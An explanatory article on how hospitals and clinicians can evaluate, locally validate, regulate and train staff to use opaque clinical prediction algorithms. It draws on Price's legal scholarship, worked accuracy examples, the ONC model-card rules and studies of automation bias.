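# Training, incentives and oversight for health-care providers that use black-box clinical algorithms

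## What is a black-box clinical algorithm, and what does it ask of providers?

A clinical algorithm is a procedure, now usually software, that takes facts about a patient and returns a prediction, an alert or a recommendation. Some are simple enough to follow. For example, a dose calculator for the blood thinner warfarin combines ordinary clinical facts with the patient's variants of two genes, and a pharmacist can explain why each item is included. A black-box clinical algorithm is one whose users cannot inspect or follow its method because it is too complex, its owner keeps it secret, or both. Most black-box software is clinical decision support, which informs clinicians but leaves the decision to them, while some acts on its own.

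Providers (hospitals, clinics and clinicians) mostly get these algorithms from developers, the companies or teams that build and maintain them, including vendors of electronic health records. A provider therefore has to decide whether to rely on a recommendation without being able to check the reasoning behind it.

W. Nicholson Price brought the term "black-box medicine" into legal scholarship in *Black-Box Medicine* (2015), defining it as "the use of opaque computational models to make decisions related to health care". That article was mostly about developers, and covered who would pay for the data, whether patents would reward the work, and how anyone would test the result. In *Medical Malpractice and Black-Box Medicine* (2017), Price asked what care the law should expect of clinicians and hospitals that use such tools. He concluded that they are badly placed to judge whether an algorithm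 is accurate but can judge how its developer built and tested it, an approach called procedural evaluation. In *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, he explained that providers, like patients and insurers, lack both the expertise and the proprietary information to tell a good algorithm from a bad one.

### Complexity, secrecy and change

In one of two degrees of complexity, which Price called literal opacity, nobody can state the relationship that the software uses. An artificial neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple computing units, and training on many examples adjusts those units. The finished network can separate scans that likely show a tumour from those that likely don't, but even its programmer cannot say how. Price compared it to a radiologist with decades of experience who can tell a dangerous shadow from a harmless one but cannot explain how she does it.

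Practical opacity is milder. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, yields a list of its factors and their weights. But a relationship among fifty variables is too complex for anyone to understand or to test as a biological hypothesis, so the list helps very little.

One might defend black-box algorithms by pointing out that doctors have long used drugs without knowing how they work. Price noted that nobody knew how aspirin worked until 1971, and that the mechanism of lithium, a standard treatment for mood disorders, was still unknown when he wrote. Clinical trials can show that a drug works even when nobody can explain why. But Price argued that black-box algorithms are poorly suited to trials because they tailor advice to very specific patient profiles, which makes it hard to group similar patients together. A trial could compare patients treated on an algorithm's advice with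 patients who get usual care, but a good result would support the algorithm as a whole and not any single recommendation. This matters most for software that picks treatments, and much less for an alert that always triggers the same response, since the hospital wants to know the alert's overall effect.

Algorithms can also be opaque because companies keep them secret. Price deliberately set secrecy aside in his 2015 article, which was about medicine that is inherently opaque to everyone. He mentioned only in passing that some companies, such as the genetic-testing firm Assurex Health, hide their algorithms. *Clearing Opacity Through Machine Learning* (2021) covers secrecy along with complexity and what Price and Rai call non-intuitiveness, meaning that a model's results do not match what experts would expect. A surprising result may be a discovery or a fluke in the data, and outsiders can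 only find out which by examining the model. Complexity also makes secrecy last longer, because competitors find a complex model harder to reverse engineer.

The difference between complexity and secrecy matters in practice to providers because a contract or a regulator can force a developer to disclose information but cannot make a neural network intelligible. Price and Rai observed that experts with full access to the algorithm, its training data and the finished model may still struggle to understand it. Yet much of what a hospital needs is easy to understand once disclosed, such as which patients supplied the data, what outcome the developer trained the software to predict, and how it performed elsewhere.

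Some products come with an explanation feature, typically a second, simpler model that approximates the original and generates reasons a person can read. The algorithm is still a black box, because the original model produces the recommendation and the simpler one cannot match it perfectly. If it could, the original would be unnecessary. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) warned that the benefits of such explanations "are not what they appear".

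The performance of a black-box algorithm can also change over time. *Big Data and Black-Box Medical Algorithms* (Price, 2018) describes the new machine-learning techniques as often both opaque and changeable, and identifies difficulties in validating them, regulating them and integrating them into practice. A developer may retrain or update the software. Even if the software stays the same, its performance can shift when the patients, the equipment or the way clinicians record things change, which is called drift. Clinicians might notice that a rule no longer suits their patients if they could follow its reasoning, but with a black box they have to measure its performance. Any such measurement describes only one version of the software at one hospital over one period.

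### From the developer to the bedside

Price and Rai give the example of WAVE, a monitoring model that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recently approved when they wrote. It predicts when a hospital patient's vital signs are about to become unstable and alerts a nurse-led team, which goes to stabilise the patient.

The developer knows the most about the algorithm's inner workings. It chose the training data, in this case the electronic records of patients who had suffered such instability, and it decides what to disclose and when to update. Even so, developers "may know that something reproducibly works, but not how or why", as Price wrote in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*. The developer is also not a neutral tester. Price noted that a company has a strong financial reason not to disprove an algorithm it already sells, and that it carries over whatever mistakes it made the first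 time.

The regulator reviews what the developer submits and decides whether the product can be sold, at least for software within its remit. In 2015 Price judged that the FDA had neither the expertise nor the resources to reproduce a company's results, and could at most check that the company's methods were appropriate. Approval also establishes less than a hospital needs to know. After hospitals introduced WAVE and its response procedure, periods of patient instability became much shorter on average, but Price and Rai cautioned that this may not in itself benefit patients, and that the evidence the FDA required was not necessarily the best available.

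The hospital decides whether to buy the product, who receives the alerts, what they must do about them, and sometimes how high a score must be to trigger one. It knows its own patients and staffing and can find out what happened to each patient afterwards. The developer has access to the algorithm's internals, so neither the developer nor the hospital can properly explain a bad result unless they share what they know.

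The clinician gets an alert, perhaps with a score, and can also observe the patient. A nurse may see that a patient looks well or that a sensor has slipped, facts the software may not have. The clinician controls the response. Babic and colleagues argued that the effectiveness of these devices depends largely on how users behave. Some users err by distrusting algorithms generally, while others show automation bias, accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

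The patient bears the consequences and usually knows the least. Patients can ask about the software or object to it only if someone tells them it was used. Price included informed consent among the questions that providers would have to answer.

### How to read an accuracy figure

Since providers cannot follow the reasoning, they depend on numbers, and five measures come up again and again.

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the algorithm flags. Specificity is the share of well patients whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Clinicians experience this last figure because they see the alerts, not the whole population.

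An algorithm can identify most ill patients and correctly clear most well ones, yet still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose an invented hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the condition, and uses an algorithm with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The algorithm flags 40 of the 50 ill patients and misses 10. It also flags 10% of the 950 well patients, which makes 95 false alerts. Only 40 of the 135 alerts are right, or about 30%. If the same software had the same sensitivity and specificity at a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 were ill, 16 of its 114 alerts would be right, or about 14%.

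| | 50 ill in 1,000 | 20 ill in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 40 | 16 |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 4 |
| False alerts | 95 | 98 |
| Total alerts | 135 | 114 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 30% | 14% |

Nothing about the algorithm has changed, and a brochure that quoted sensitivity and specificity would be accurate for both hospitals. But staff at the first must check between three and four patients to find one who is ill, and staff at the second must check about seven. In general, with prevalence meaning the share of patients who have the condition:

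positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The example favors the software by assuming that its sensitivity and specificity stay the same at the second hospital. They may well fall if that hospital's patients are ill in different ways or its staff keep records differently.

The other two measures concern the score behind the alert. Most of these algorithms compute a score for each patient, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but produces more false alerts. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen well one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Developers often report the AUC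 first, but it doesn't show how many alerts a ward will get or how many of them will be right.

Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches actual risk. If a well-calibrated algorithm assigns a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 of them will have the condition. An algorithm can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If a developer halved every score, the AUC would stay the same, but all the risk estimates would be wrong. Calibration can also worsen when an algorithm is moved to another hospital. If the software in the example reported a 30% risk with each alert, that figure would be correct on average at the first hospital but about double the actual risk at the second.

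### How many clinicians use these tools

The best-known American figure for physicians' use of AI comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 physicians answered in January and February 2026. According to the association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), 81% use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% in 2023.

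The report behind the release defines the 81% more loosely, as "awareness or use". The figure combines the 72% who named at least one use in their practice with the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The 2023 survey did not offer the "unsure" answer, so the fairer comparison is 72% with 38%, which is a little under double. This comparison is still rough because the list of uses also changed between surveys.

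Much of this use is also unlike a bedside alert. The most common application was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), followed by writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%). Only 17% reported assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. A tool that drafts a billing code is not a black-box clinical algorithm in any useful sense, but one that summarises treatment standards for a doctor who acts on the summary may well be. The share of physicians who knowingly use software like WAVE is probably closer to 17% than to 81%, but neither figure measures it. The American Medical Association relied on physicians' own reports and did not verify what their organisations had installed, so the survey cannot show how many hospitals run predictive algorithms. Physicians may be unaware of some that run in the background of the records system.

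### Why the first years are hardest

*Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) found only limited examples of successful use in clinical practice. Physicians have taken up AI quickly since then, but each hospital that installs a new algorithm still starts with almost no results of its own, and those results build up slowly. If the software at the invented hospital catches 40 of the first 50 ill patients, the measured sensitivity is 80%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly lie between about 67% and 89%. At the hospital with 20 ill patients, the range for the same measured sensitivity is roughly 58% to 92%, which covers both a good product and a poor one. After a substantial update by the developer, a hospital may have to start the count again.

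An algorithm's accuracy is even harder to judge once clinicians act on its output. If a nurse responds to an alert and prevents a crisis, the records may show that the patient never became unstable, so the correct alert looks false. A silent trial avoids this problem by running the algorithm on live patients without showing clinicians its output.

The law also gives providers little guidance in these years. Negligence cases usually depend on the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would do in the circumstances. A new tool has little settled practice to compare with, and courts have had few chances to clarify the standard. *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (2024) found that the existing liability framework leaves patients, providers, manufacturers and policymakers unsure who will be responsible for injuries that AI causes. When the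 American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI, clear liability frameworks ranked highest on average.

Providers are also new to these algorithms. In the same survey, 27% of physicians had received no training in AI from any source, and only 11% of those who had received some said they had had a lot. Clinicians learn how far to trust a colleague or a laboratory test partly by seeing how often each turns out to be right. They have not yet had that chance with a newly installed algorithm, and the hospital has few local figures on its accuracy to give them instead.

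## What can a hospital learn about an algorithm it cannot inspect?

A hospital that cannot follow an algorithm's reasoning can still find out who built it, how they tested it and how well it performs on the hospital's own patients. In *Medical Malpractice and Black-Box Medicine*, Price argued that the law can and should require providers to take due care in evaluating the first two. Because providers are poorly suited to judge accuracy directly, he proposed this procedural evaluation as a middle course between learning as much as they can about how developers build and verify an algorithm and relying on the developer's assurances. Providers would check the developer's expertise and whether independent external validation is available, which is a test on patients from places that did not supply the training data. Hospitals would owe this care when they install an algorithm, and clinicians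 when they use it to treat someone.

Hospitals already judge many things without inspecting how they work. A panel appointing a surgeon looks at her training, references and results, and nobody on the panel needs to be able to perform the operation. Her results count for more than her training. An algorithm's results likewise count for more than its developer's expertise, because a skilled team can build a poor product. External validation measures how the product itself performs, and it should be independent because the developer has a financial interest in the result.

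### What procedure reveals and what it misses

The details of how a developer tested an algorithm can reveal faults that a headline accuracy figure does not show. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, reviewed AI tools for six groups of neurological disease. A hospital committee could spot several of the problems they describe without understanding any of the models.

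The way developers divide their data can inflate an algorithm's test results. Some studies of dementia split brain scans image by image, so scans of the same person can end up in both the training set and the test set. The software can then score well partly because it was trained on other scans of the same patients. To check for this, a committee only has to ask whether the developer kept all of each patient's scans in the same set.

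An algorithm's measured accuracy also depends on the comparison group. One smartwatch system for Parkinson's disease had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 91.2% when distinguishing patients with Parkinson's from a control group, but 72.4% when distinguishing them from people with conditions that doctors might confuse with Parkinson's. A neurologist needs the lower figure because most patients referred to her have some medical condition.

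A committee should also ask what the developer trained the software to predict. *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* (Price, 2019) cites a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that hospitals widely used to identify high-risk patients. The algorithm predicted health-care costs, and because American health care spends less on Black patients than on comparable white patients, it was racially biased. Anyone who knew that it used cost as a proxy for illness could have seen this danger without inspecting the model.

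Procedural evaluation also helps a hospital avoid concluding too much from a good study. Zahran and colleagues set out five kinds of evidence and what each supports:

| Evidence | What a hospital may conclude |
|---|---|
| Test on the developer's own past data | The method is technically feasible |
| Test on an independent group of patients | The algorithm carries over to the setting tested |
| Live use, with outcomes chosen beforehand | It performs well in the clinic, or improves the workflow |
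| Authorisation and monitored use | Clinicians may use it for the authorised purpose |
| Controlled study of patients' results | It benefits the kind of patients studied |

Not every product gathers these kinds of evidence in order. A regulator may authorise a product before anyone has shown that it helps patients, and a product can do well on one kind of evidence and fail on the next. In a randomised trial with 243 stroke patients at four centres, software that detected blocked arteries on scans and messaged the treatment team cut the time to clot removal by 11 minutes. But a prospective study of software that prioritised scans showing bleeding in the brain found that radiologists reported them no faster. Zahran and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate such contrasts, so their review shows what can go wrong but not how often.

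Even a thorough review of procedure cannot confirm any single recommendation. It describes the version the developer tested, which may not be the one on sale. The second row of the table supports a conclusion only about "the setting tested", not about the hospital's own setting.

### Why performance changes between hospitals

Zahran and colleagues report on an algorithm that was less accurate at new sites. Researchers developed it to screen recorded speech for Parkinson's disease, using data from 1,306 people, 392 of whom had the disease. Its AUC was 0.889 on a random part of the data set aside for testing, but 0.821 and 0.784 on two sets of recordings from clinical sites outside that data.

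The people at a new site may be older or at a different stage of disease, and the microphones or scanners may differ. Staff habits also affect hospital records. If nurses at one hospital take a blood pressure every hour and nurses at another take it every six hours, software that learned from the first will have fewer readings to use at the second. Some hospitals order a particular blood test for everyone and others only when a doctor is worried, so the mere presence of a result carries different information in the two places.

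Price argued that such problems will follow a pattern, because developers usually train medical AI at academic medical centres and other leading hospitals, but one of its main promises is to bring expert-level care to community hospitals, rural clinics and poorer countries, where patients and resources are different. Developers choose leading hospitals because they collect the best data, and he thought that reputation, FDA approval, tort liability and insurers' payment rules also encourage this choice. He called the resulting errors contextual bias, which can arise even if the care in the training data was excellent and free of prejudice.

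His main example is Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer centre in New York. Doctors there may reasonably give a patient a powerful mix of chemotherapy drugs with potentially fatal side effects, because specialist nurses are on hand to spot problems and intervene. In a community hospital without those nurses, a milder treatment may be the better choice. Software trained only on Sloan Kettering's records cannot account for the missing nurses.

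This fault differs from the one in the Parkinson's study and is harder to catch. The Parkinson's system became worse at telling who was ill, which any external validation would detect. In the chemotherapy example, the software might predict the tumour's response perfectly and still recommend the wrong treatment for that hospital, so a validation that checked only its predictions would miss the fault. A hospital considering buying software that recommends treatments therefore has to ask what staff and equipment the recommendations depend on.

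Price accepted that all medicine has this problem, since doctors also train at leading hospitals and then work elsewhere, and researchers test drugs on patients unlike many of those who later take them. But he thought medical AI was more likely to mislead, because people expect it to tailor its advice to the setting and learn from its results. It can do neither without data from settings outside those leading hospitals, and its opacity hides the failure. He also warned against rejecting imperfect tools that would still help patients who now get little care. Developers can choose to test for the problem. Price cites a team that validated a model for diabetic eye disease in Zambia after it had been trained on patients in Singapore.

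Price wrote in 2019 that he could not yet point to cases where contextual bias had caused trouble. The speech study now supports his claim about weaker predictions in new places, but it does not test the one about treatments that a hospital lacks the staff to deliver.

His later article also complicates his earlier advice. If the most expert developers work with the leading hospitals, a small hospital that chooses software for its developer's expertise may get a product trained at hospitals with very different patients and resources. For that small hospital, an external validation at two or three ordinary community hospitals is a better guide than the developer's reputation.

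### Local validation and the silent trial

A hospital can get some of the missing information through local validation, which means testing the algorithm on its own patients. This requires the algorithm's scores, the patients' records and a good deal of staff time, but not access to the algorithm's internals.

Suppose a hospital is considering an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Before looking at any results, the hospital writes down which patients the alert will cover, who will receive it, how they will respond, and which version of the software it is testing. It also writes down which results would lead it to reject the alert, because people who have spent months on the project will otherwise be tempted to accept any result.

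Next the hospital decides who counts as having sepsis. Sepsis has no single definitive test, so billing codes, laboratory criteria and doctors' review of the records will produce different lists of patients. The same software may look good against one list and poor against another. A sound approach is to have two clinicians review the records without seeing the software's scores, and a third settle disagreements.

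The hospital can then run the software on past patients, but it must use only the information that staff had entered by the time of each score. If the software uses antibiotic orders as an input, it may raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspects an infection. An alert that arrives after the doctor has started treatment is accurate but useless, so the hospital should count an alert as a success only if it came before staff acted. It should also count patients rather than individual scores, since software that recalculates every 15 minutes produces 96 scores per patient per day.

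If the results on past patients are poor, the hospital can stop there at little expense. If they are good, it moves on to a silent trial, connecting the software to live records without showing clinicians the output. The hospital often spends the first few weeks fixing technical faults that past data would not show, such as laboratory results that arrive late or a field that the software expects in different units. It then restarts the count.

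After the patients leave, the reviewers determine who had sepsis. They need to check some unflagged patients as well as the flagged ones, because otherwise the hospital learns how many alerts were right but not how many cases the software missed. If there are too many unflagged patients to review, the reviewers can check a random sample, as long as the hospital scales the result up to the whole group.

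The hospital can then calculate sensitivity, positive predictive value, calibration and the number of alerts per shift, and see whether the results are worse for some groups of patients. If it wants to adjust the alert threshold, it should choose the new threshold using one batch of patients and check it on a later batch, because a threshold picked to suit one batch will look better on that batch than it will in use.

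Silent trials raise an ethical problem. The software may correctly flag a patient whom nobody is treating, and it is hard for anyone watching the scores to justify doing nothing. But if they intervene, the result no longer shows what would have happened without the software. Hospitals usually avoid this by keeping the scores sealed until the patient has left. This is defensible because the hospital does not yet know whether the alerts are useful and patients get the same care as before, but it becomes less defensible the longer a trial runs with good results.

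A silent trial also cannot show whether the alerts will help anyone. Nurses may ignore them, or may already know about most of the patients they flag. For example, a silent trial of the software for detecting bleeding in the brain would have measured its accuracy but not how fast radiologists would report the scans.

### How many cases a small hospital needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of ill patients, not on the total number of patients. A common approximation for the number needed is:

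number of ill patients = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

In this formula, p is the sensitivity the hospital expects, and d is the margin of error it will accept at 95% confidence. A hospital that expects a sensitivity of 80% and accepts a margin of 10 percentage points needs 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01, or about 62 ill patients. Because d is squared, halving the margin of error requires four times as many ill patients.

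Suppose a small hospital admits 2,000 patients a year, a large one admits 20,000, and 2% of patients at each develop the condition. The small hospital sees 40 cases a year and the large one 400.

| Margin of error | Ill patients needed | Time at small hospital | Time at large hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points either way | 28 | 8 months | 4 weeks |
| 10 points either way | 62 | 19 months | 8 weeks |
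| 5 points either way | 246 | 6 years | 7 months |

For most purposes, the precision in the middle row is about the least worth having, since it is enough to distinguish software that catches 80% of cases from software that catches 60%. The small hospital would need more than a year and a half to reach that precision, and the developer may have updated the software by then. For an outcome that affects only 1 patient in 200, the hospital would need about six years.

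A small number of cases can also be falsely reassuring. Software that misses a quarter of all cases would still catch all of the first ten about 6% of the time, and staff who see that result may well conclude that it never misses.

A small hospital can learn other things much sooner. It knows the number of alerts per shift within a few weeks. It can also estimate the share of alerts that are right sooner than it can estimate sensitivity, because there are more alerts than cases to count. With the figures used earlier for a hospital where 2% of patients are ill, the software would produce about 228 alerts a year, of which 14% would be right. The hospital would need about 185 alerts, or around ten months of use, to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points. It can therefore find out whether an alert will waste its nurses' time long before it knows how many patients the alert misses.

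The hospital can collect cases faster in two ways. It can use five years of past records, which would supply about 200 cases at once, though the oldest may reflect different equipment and practice. Or it can pool its results with those of similar hospitals that run the same version of the algorithm. Pooling works only if the hospitals really are similar and agree on who counts as ill, and the resulting average may not fit any one of them. Even so, pooling is probably the only realistic way for a small hospital to get a usable estimate of sensitivity for a rare outcome.

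### What American developers had to disclose

Both procedural evaluation and local validation work better if the developer discloses how it built and tested the software. American rules briefly required much of this disclosure. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies electronic records software. Certification matters because providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, and 99% of hospitals reported having such software in 2024.

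ONC's HTI-1 rule added disclosure duties for "decision support interventions", the agency's term for clinical decision support. Certified software had to meet them by the end of 2024, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Analysis* (2023), a summary by a health-technology association. For predictive tools, there were 31 items to disclose, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, lists what they covered: who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. People often called this set of disclosures a model card.

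Some of the attributes directly concern differences between hospitals. The rule in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) includes the tool's validity and fairness "in local data", how often someone checks both, and how often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance when problems appear. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* explains that ONC recommended that organisations use the attributes to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

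The duty applied only to tools that the records developer supplied, which ONC (2024) defined as those the developer had authored, developed or explicitly offered to its customers. A hospital that built its own algorithm, or bought one that its records developer did not supply, got no model card under the rule. HTI-1 also mainly required disclosure. The disclosures could show that nobody had tested a tool at an outside hospital, but the rule did not require anyone to do so.

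In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop the source attributes as part of a much larger deregulatory rule called HTI-5. It received more than 6,400 public comments on the proposal. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were. ONC retreated on many other points, removing 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it went ahead with its proposal on the model cards.

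ONC finalised the removal in its HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026 and published the rule in the Federal Register two days later. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* lists the deleted requirements, including the duties to support the source attributes and give users access to them, and a separate duty on developers to manage the risks of predictive tools. All of these duties end on 28 December 2026.

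ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients. It also said that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Price wrote in 2019 that users would probably ignore labels describing an algorithm's training, and that such labels would be hard to design. He added that if users did follow the labels, the algorithms would never reach the smaller hospitals they were supposed to help.

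But the evidence on use came from developers, who bore the cost of the cards, and it concerned clinicians at the bedside. Some commenters pointed out that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety. A committee deciding whether to install the software has much more reason to read about training data than a nurse on a night shift does. The fact that few bedside clinicians opened the cards is therefore weak evidence that hospitals had no use for them.

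A hospital that wants this information must now obtain it by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and asking for them again with every update. That is sensible advice, and the old list at least gives hospitals a ready-made set of questions. But small rural hospitals are less able than large systems to insist on such a term, and they need the information more because they take so long to build up results of their own. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that commenters also worried developers might bring back, as paid extras, functions they no longer have to provide. ONC replied that customers were probably already paying for those functions and might now see the price of each. ONC may return to the oversight of AI in its next rule, HTI-6, according to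 Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), though it is unclear whether it will propose new disclosure duties.

### Is tested reliability enough?

Everything so far assumes that a hospital may rely on an algorithm it does not understand if the test results are good enough. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about that.

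Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend the assumption. They begin with add-on programs meant to explain a black box. Suppose one algorithm classifies skin cancers and a second program reports that the size, shape and colour of the mole led to the result. The doctor now needs a reason to believe that the second program describes the first one correctly. If the second program is opaque too, the doctor is no better off, and adding a third program to explain the second raises the same question again. Durán and Jongsma conclude that such explanations move the problem without solving it.

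They propose basing trust on reliability instead, a view they call computational reliabilism. A doctor can be justified in believing a result if there is good evidence from outside the algorithm that the process behind it is reliable. This gives Price's procedural evaluation a philosophical basis, although he arrived at it through negligence law.

Durán and Jongsma argue that reliability justifies a doctor in believing an algorithm's result, but not by itself in acting on it. An algorithm may correctly predict that surgery would extend a patient's life by a year, but the patient may still prefer to spend the time he has at home. However accurate the algorithm is, someone has to weigh its result against what the patient wants.

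Their argument works well against add-on explanations but is weaker against models simple enough to read from the start, because the rules a doctor reads are then the model itself and no second program needs checking. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin favours such models and, as Durán and Jongsma report, would exclude black boxes from sensitive fields such as medicine altogether. They reply that this would give up much of what makes AI useful in medicine. Their reply assumes that readable models are less capable. That is partly a factual question, and the answer may differ between scans and a short list of blood tests.

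The philosopher Alex John London argues that if simpler models make more mistakes, a blanket preference for them is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that patients gain something in return. Patients seem to lean towards his view, since participants in a citizens' jury study were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in health care than in other fields. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a preference for accurate black boxes may itself be a lethal prejudice.

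Hatherley and colleagues point out that patients benefit from what clinicians do with a result, which depends only partly on the result's accuracy. Clinicians may distrust a black box and ignore it. Some may not even want maximum accuracy. In interviews by Carrie Cai and colleagues, one pathologist was content for the software to mark suspicious areas roughly, since the pathologist would look at them anyway. For that purpose, knowing why the software picked an area may help more than a slightly better choice of areas. Hatherley and colleagues also question whether interpretable models have to be less accurate.

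A less accurate model can help more patients if clinicians act on its alerts more often. Suppose that, out of 100 ill patients, a black box flags 90 and a readable model flags 80. If clinicians act on 60% of the black box's correct alerts and 75% of the readable model's, 54 patients get help with the black box and 60 with the readable model. With these accuracy figures, the readable model helps more patients whenever clinicians act on its correct alerts more than 1.125 times as often as on the black box's.

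But if readable reasons only make clinicians more willing to act, they will also act on more false alerts, and some patients will get treatment they do not need. The readable model has to help clinicians tell correct alerts from false ones. Testing whether it does requires experiments on clinicians, because the philosophical argument cannot settle the question. London's demand for concrete assurance is fair, but it also applies to black boxes, since their extra accuracy does not guarantee that patients benefit.

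How much a hospital needs to know about an algorithm's reasons also depends on what the algorithm is used for. If a nurse examines the patient after every alert, whatever triggered it, the hospital mostly needs evidence from testing that the alerts are reliable. Understandable reasons are more useful when software recommends one drug over another, because the doctor often has no quick way to check the recommendation.

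A hospital can test part of this by running a readable model alongside the black box in the same silent trial. For a small hospital, the comparison will often be inconclusive. If one model catches 80% of cases and the other 85%, the difference among 62 ill patients is about three people, which could easily be chance. The hospital then cannot confirm that the black box is more accurate on its patients, and it has good reason to choose the model its clinicians can read unless larger outside studies show a clear advantage for the black box.

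## What training do clinicians need, and does it work?

Testing measures how often an algorithm is right, but patients benefit only if clinicians respond sensibly to its output. A clinician has to know what the tool is for and where it fails, weigh its output against the other evidence about the patient, and be able to work without it. A lecture can cover the tool's purpose and limits, but clinicians often have to weigh its output in a hurry, and their ability to work without it may fade if they don't practise.

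Clinicians can err by accepting a wrong output (automation bias) or by rejecting a correct one (under-reliance). In the invented hospital, 40 of the 135 alerts were right, so a flagged patient had about a 30% chance of being ill. If a nurse examined each flagged patient and found something worrying in 70% of those who were ill and 20% of those who were well, that would be 28 ill patients and 19 well ones. A worrying examination would therefore raise the chance of illness to about 60%, and a reassuring one would lower it to 12 in 88, or about 14%.

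A nurse who treats every alert as correct will start treatment for 95 well patients, while one who dismisses every alert after a reassuring examination will miss 12 ill patients. At a 14% risk, nearly three times the hospital average, the sensible response may be to re-examine the patient in an hour. These figures hold only if the nurse and the algorithm make their mistakes independently. If both rely on the same faulty blood pressure reading, the examination adds much less information.

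### What a session on one tool should contain

A general course on AI cannot teach these figures, because they are specific to one product at one hospital. Clinicians also seem to want them early. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites research in which clinicians being introduced to a diagnostic AI wanted to know its training data, known limitations and design objectives before seeing its predictions for individual patients.

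A session on a sepsis alert could begin with the patients it covers, the response the hospital expects, and the information the software does not have, such as a nurse's impression that a patient looks unwell. The trainer should then give the local results as counts, because "Three alerts in ten are right, and the software misses one ill patient in five" is easier to use on a ward than an AUC. If the hospital has only a few months of results, the trainer should say how uncertain they are.

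Most of the remaining time should go to practice on past cases, with some wrong outputs among them. These should include patients whom the software missed as well as false alerts. Staff decide what they would do, and the trainer then works out two rates:

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ wrong outputs shown

under-reliance = correct outputs rejected ÷ correct outputs shown

The trainer needs both rates because a warning to be careful can reduce over-reliance simply by making clinicians reject more outputs, whether correct or wrong. A clinician who ignores the software never accepts a wrong output but gets no benefit from the correct ones.

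The order of the practice cases may matter too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated the mammograms correctly.

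| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment did not test how much the ten correct suggestions contributed, but a developer's demonstration that shows only successes could plausibly build the same unearned confidence, which a trainer can avoid by including an error among the first few cases.

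The session should end with instructions on whom to call when a clinician and the software disagree about a patient who may be in danger, how to report a suspected fault, and what to do when the system is down. Staff need a shorter version of the session after any update that changes the software's results.

### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

Clinicians might need little training to spot software's mistakes if the software showed its reasons. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this between April 2022 and January 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, they recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned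 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises results showing that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from deliberately biased models, and explanations did not prevent the drop. The explanations contained evidence that the models were faulty, but clinicians mostly could not use it.

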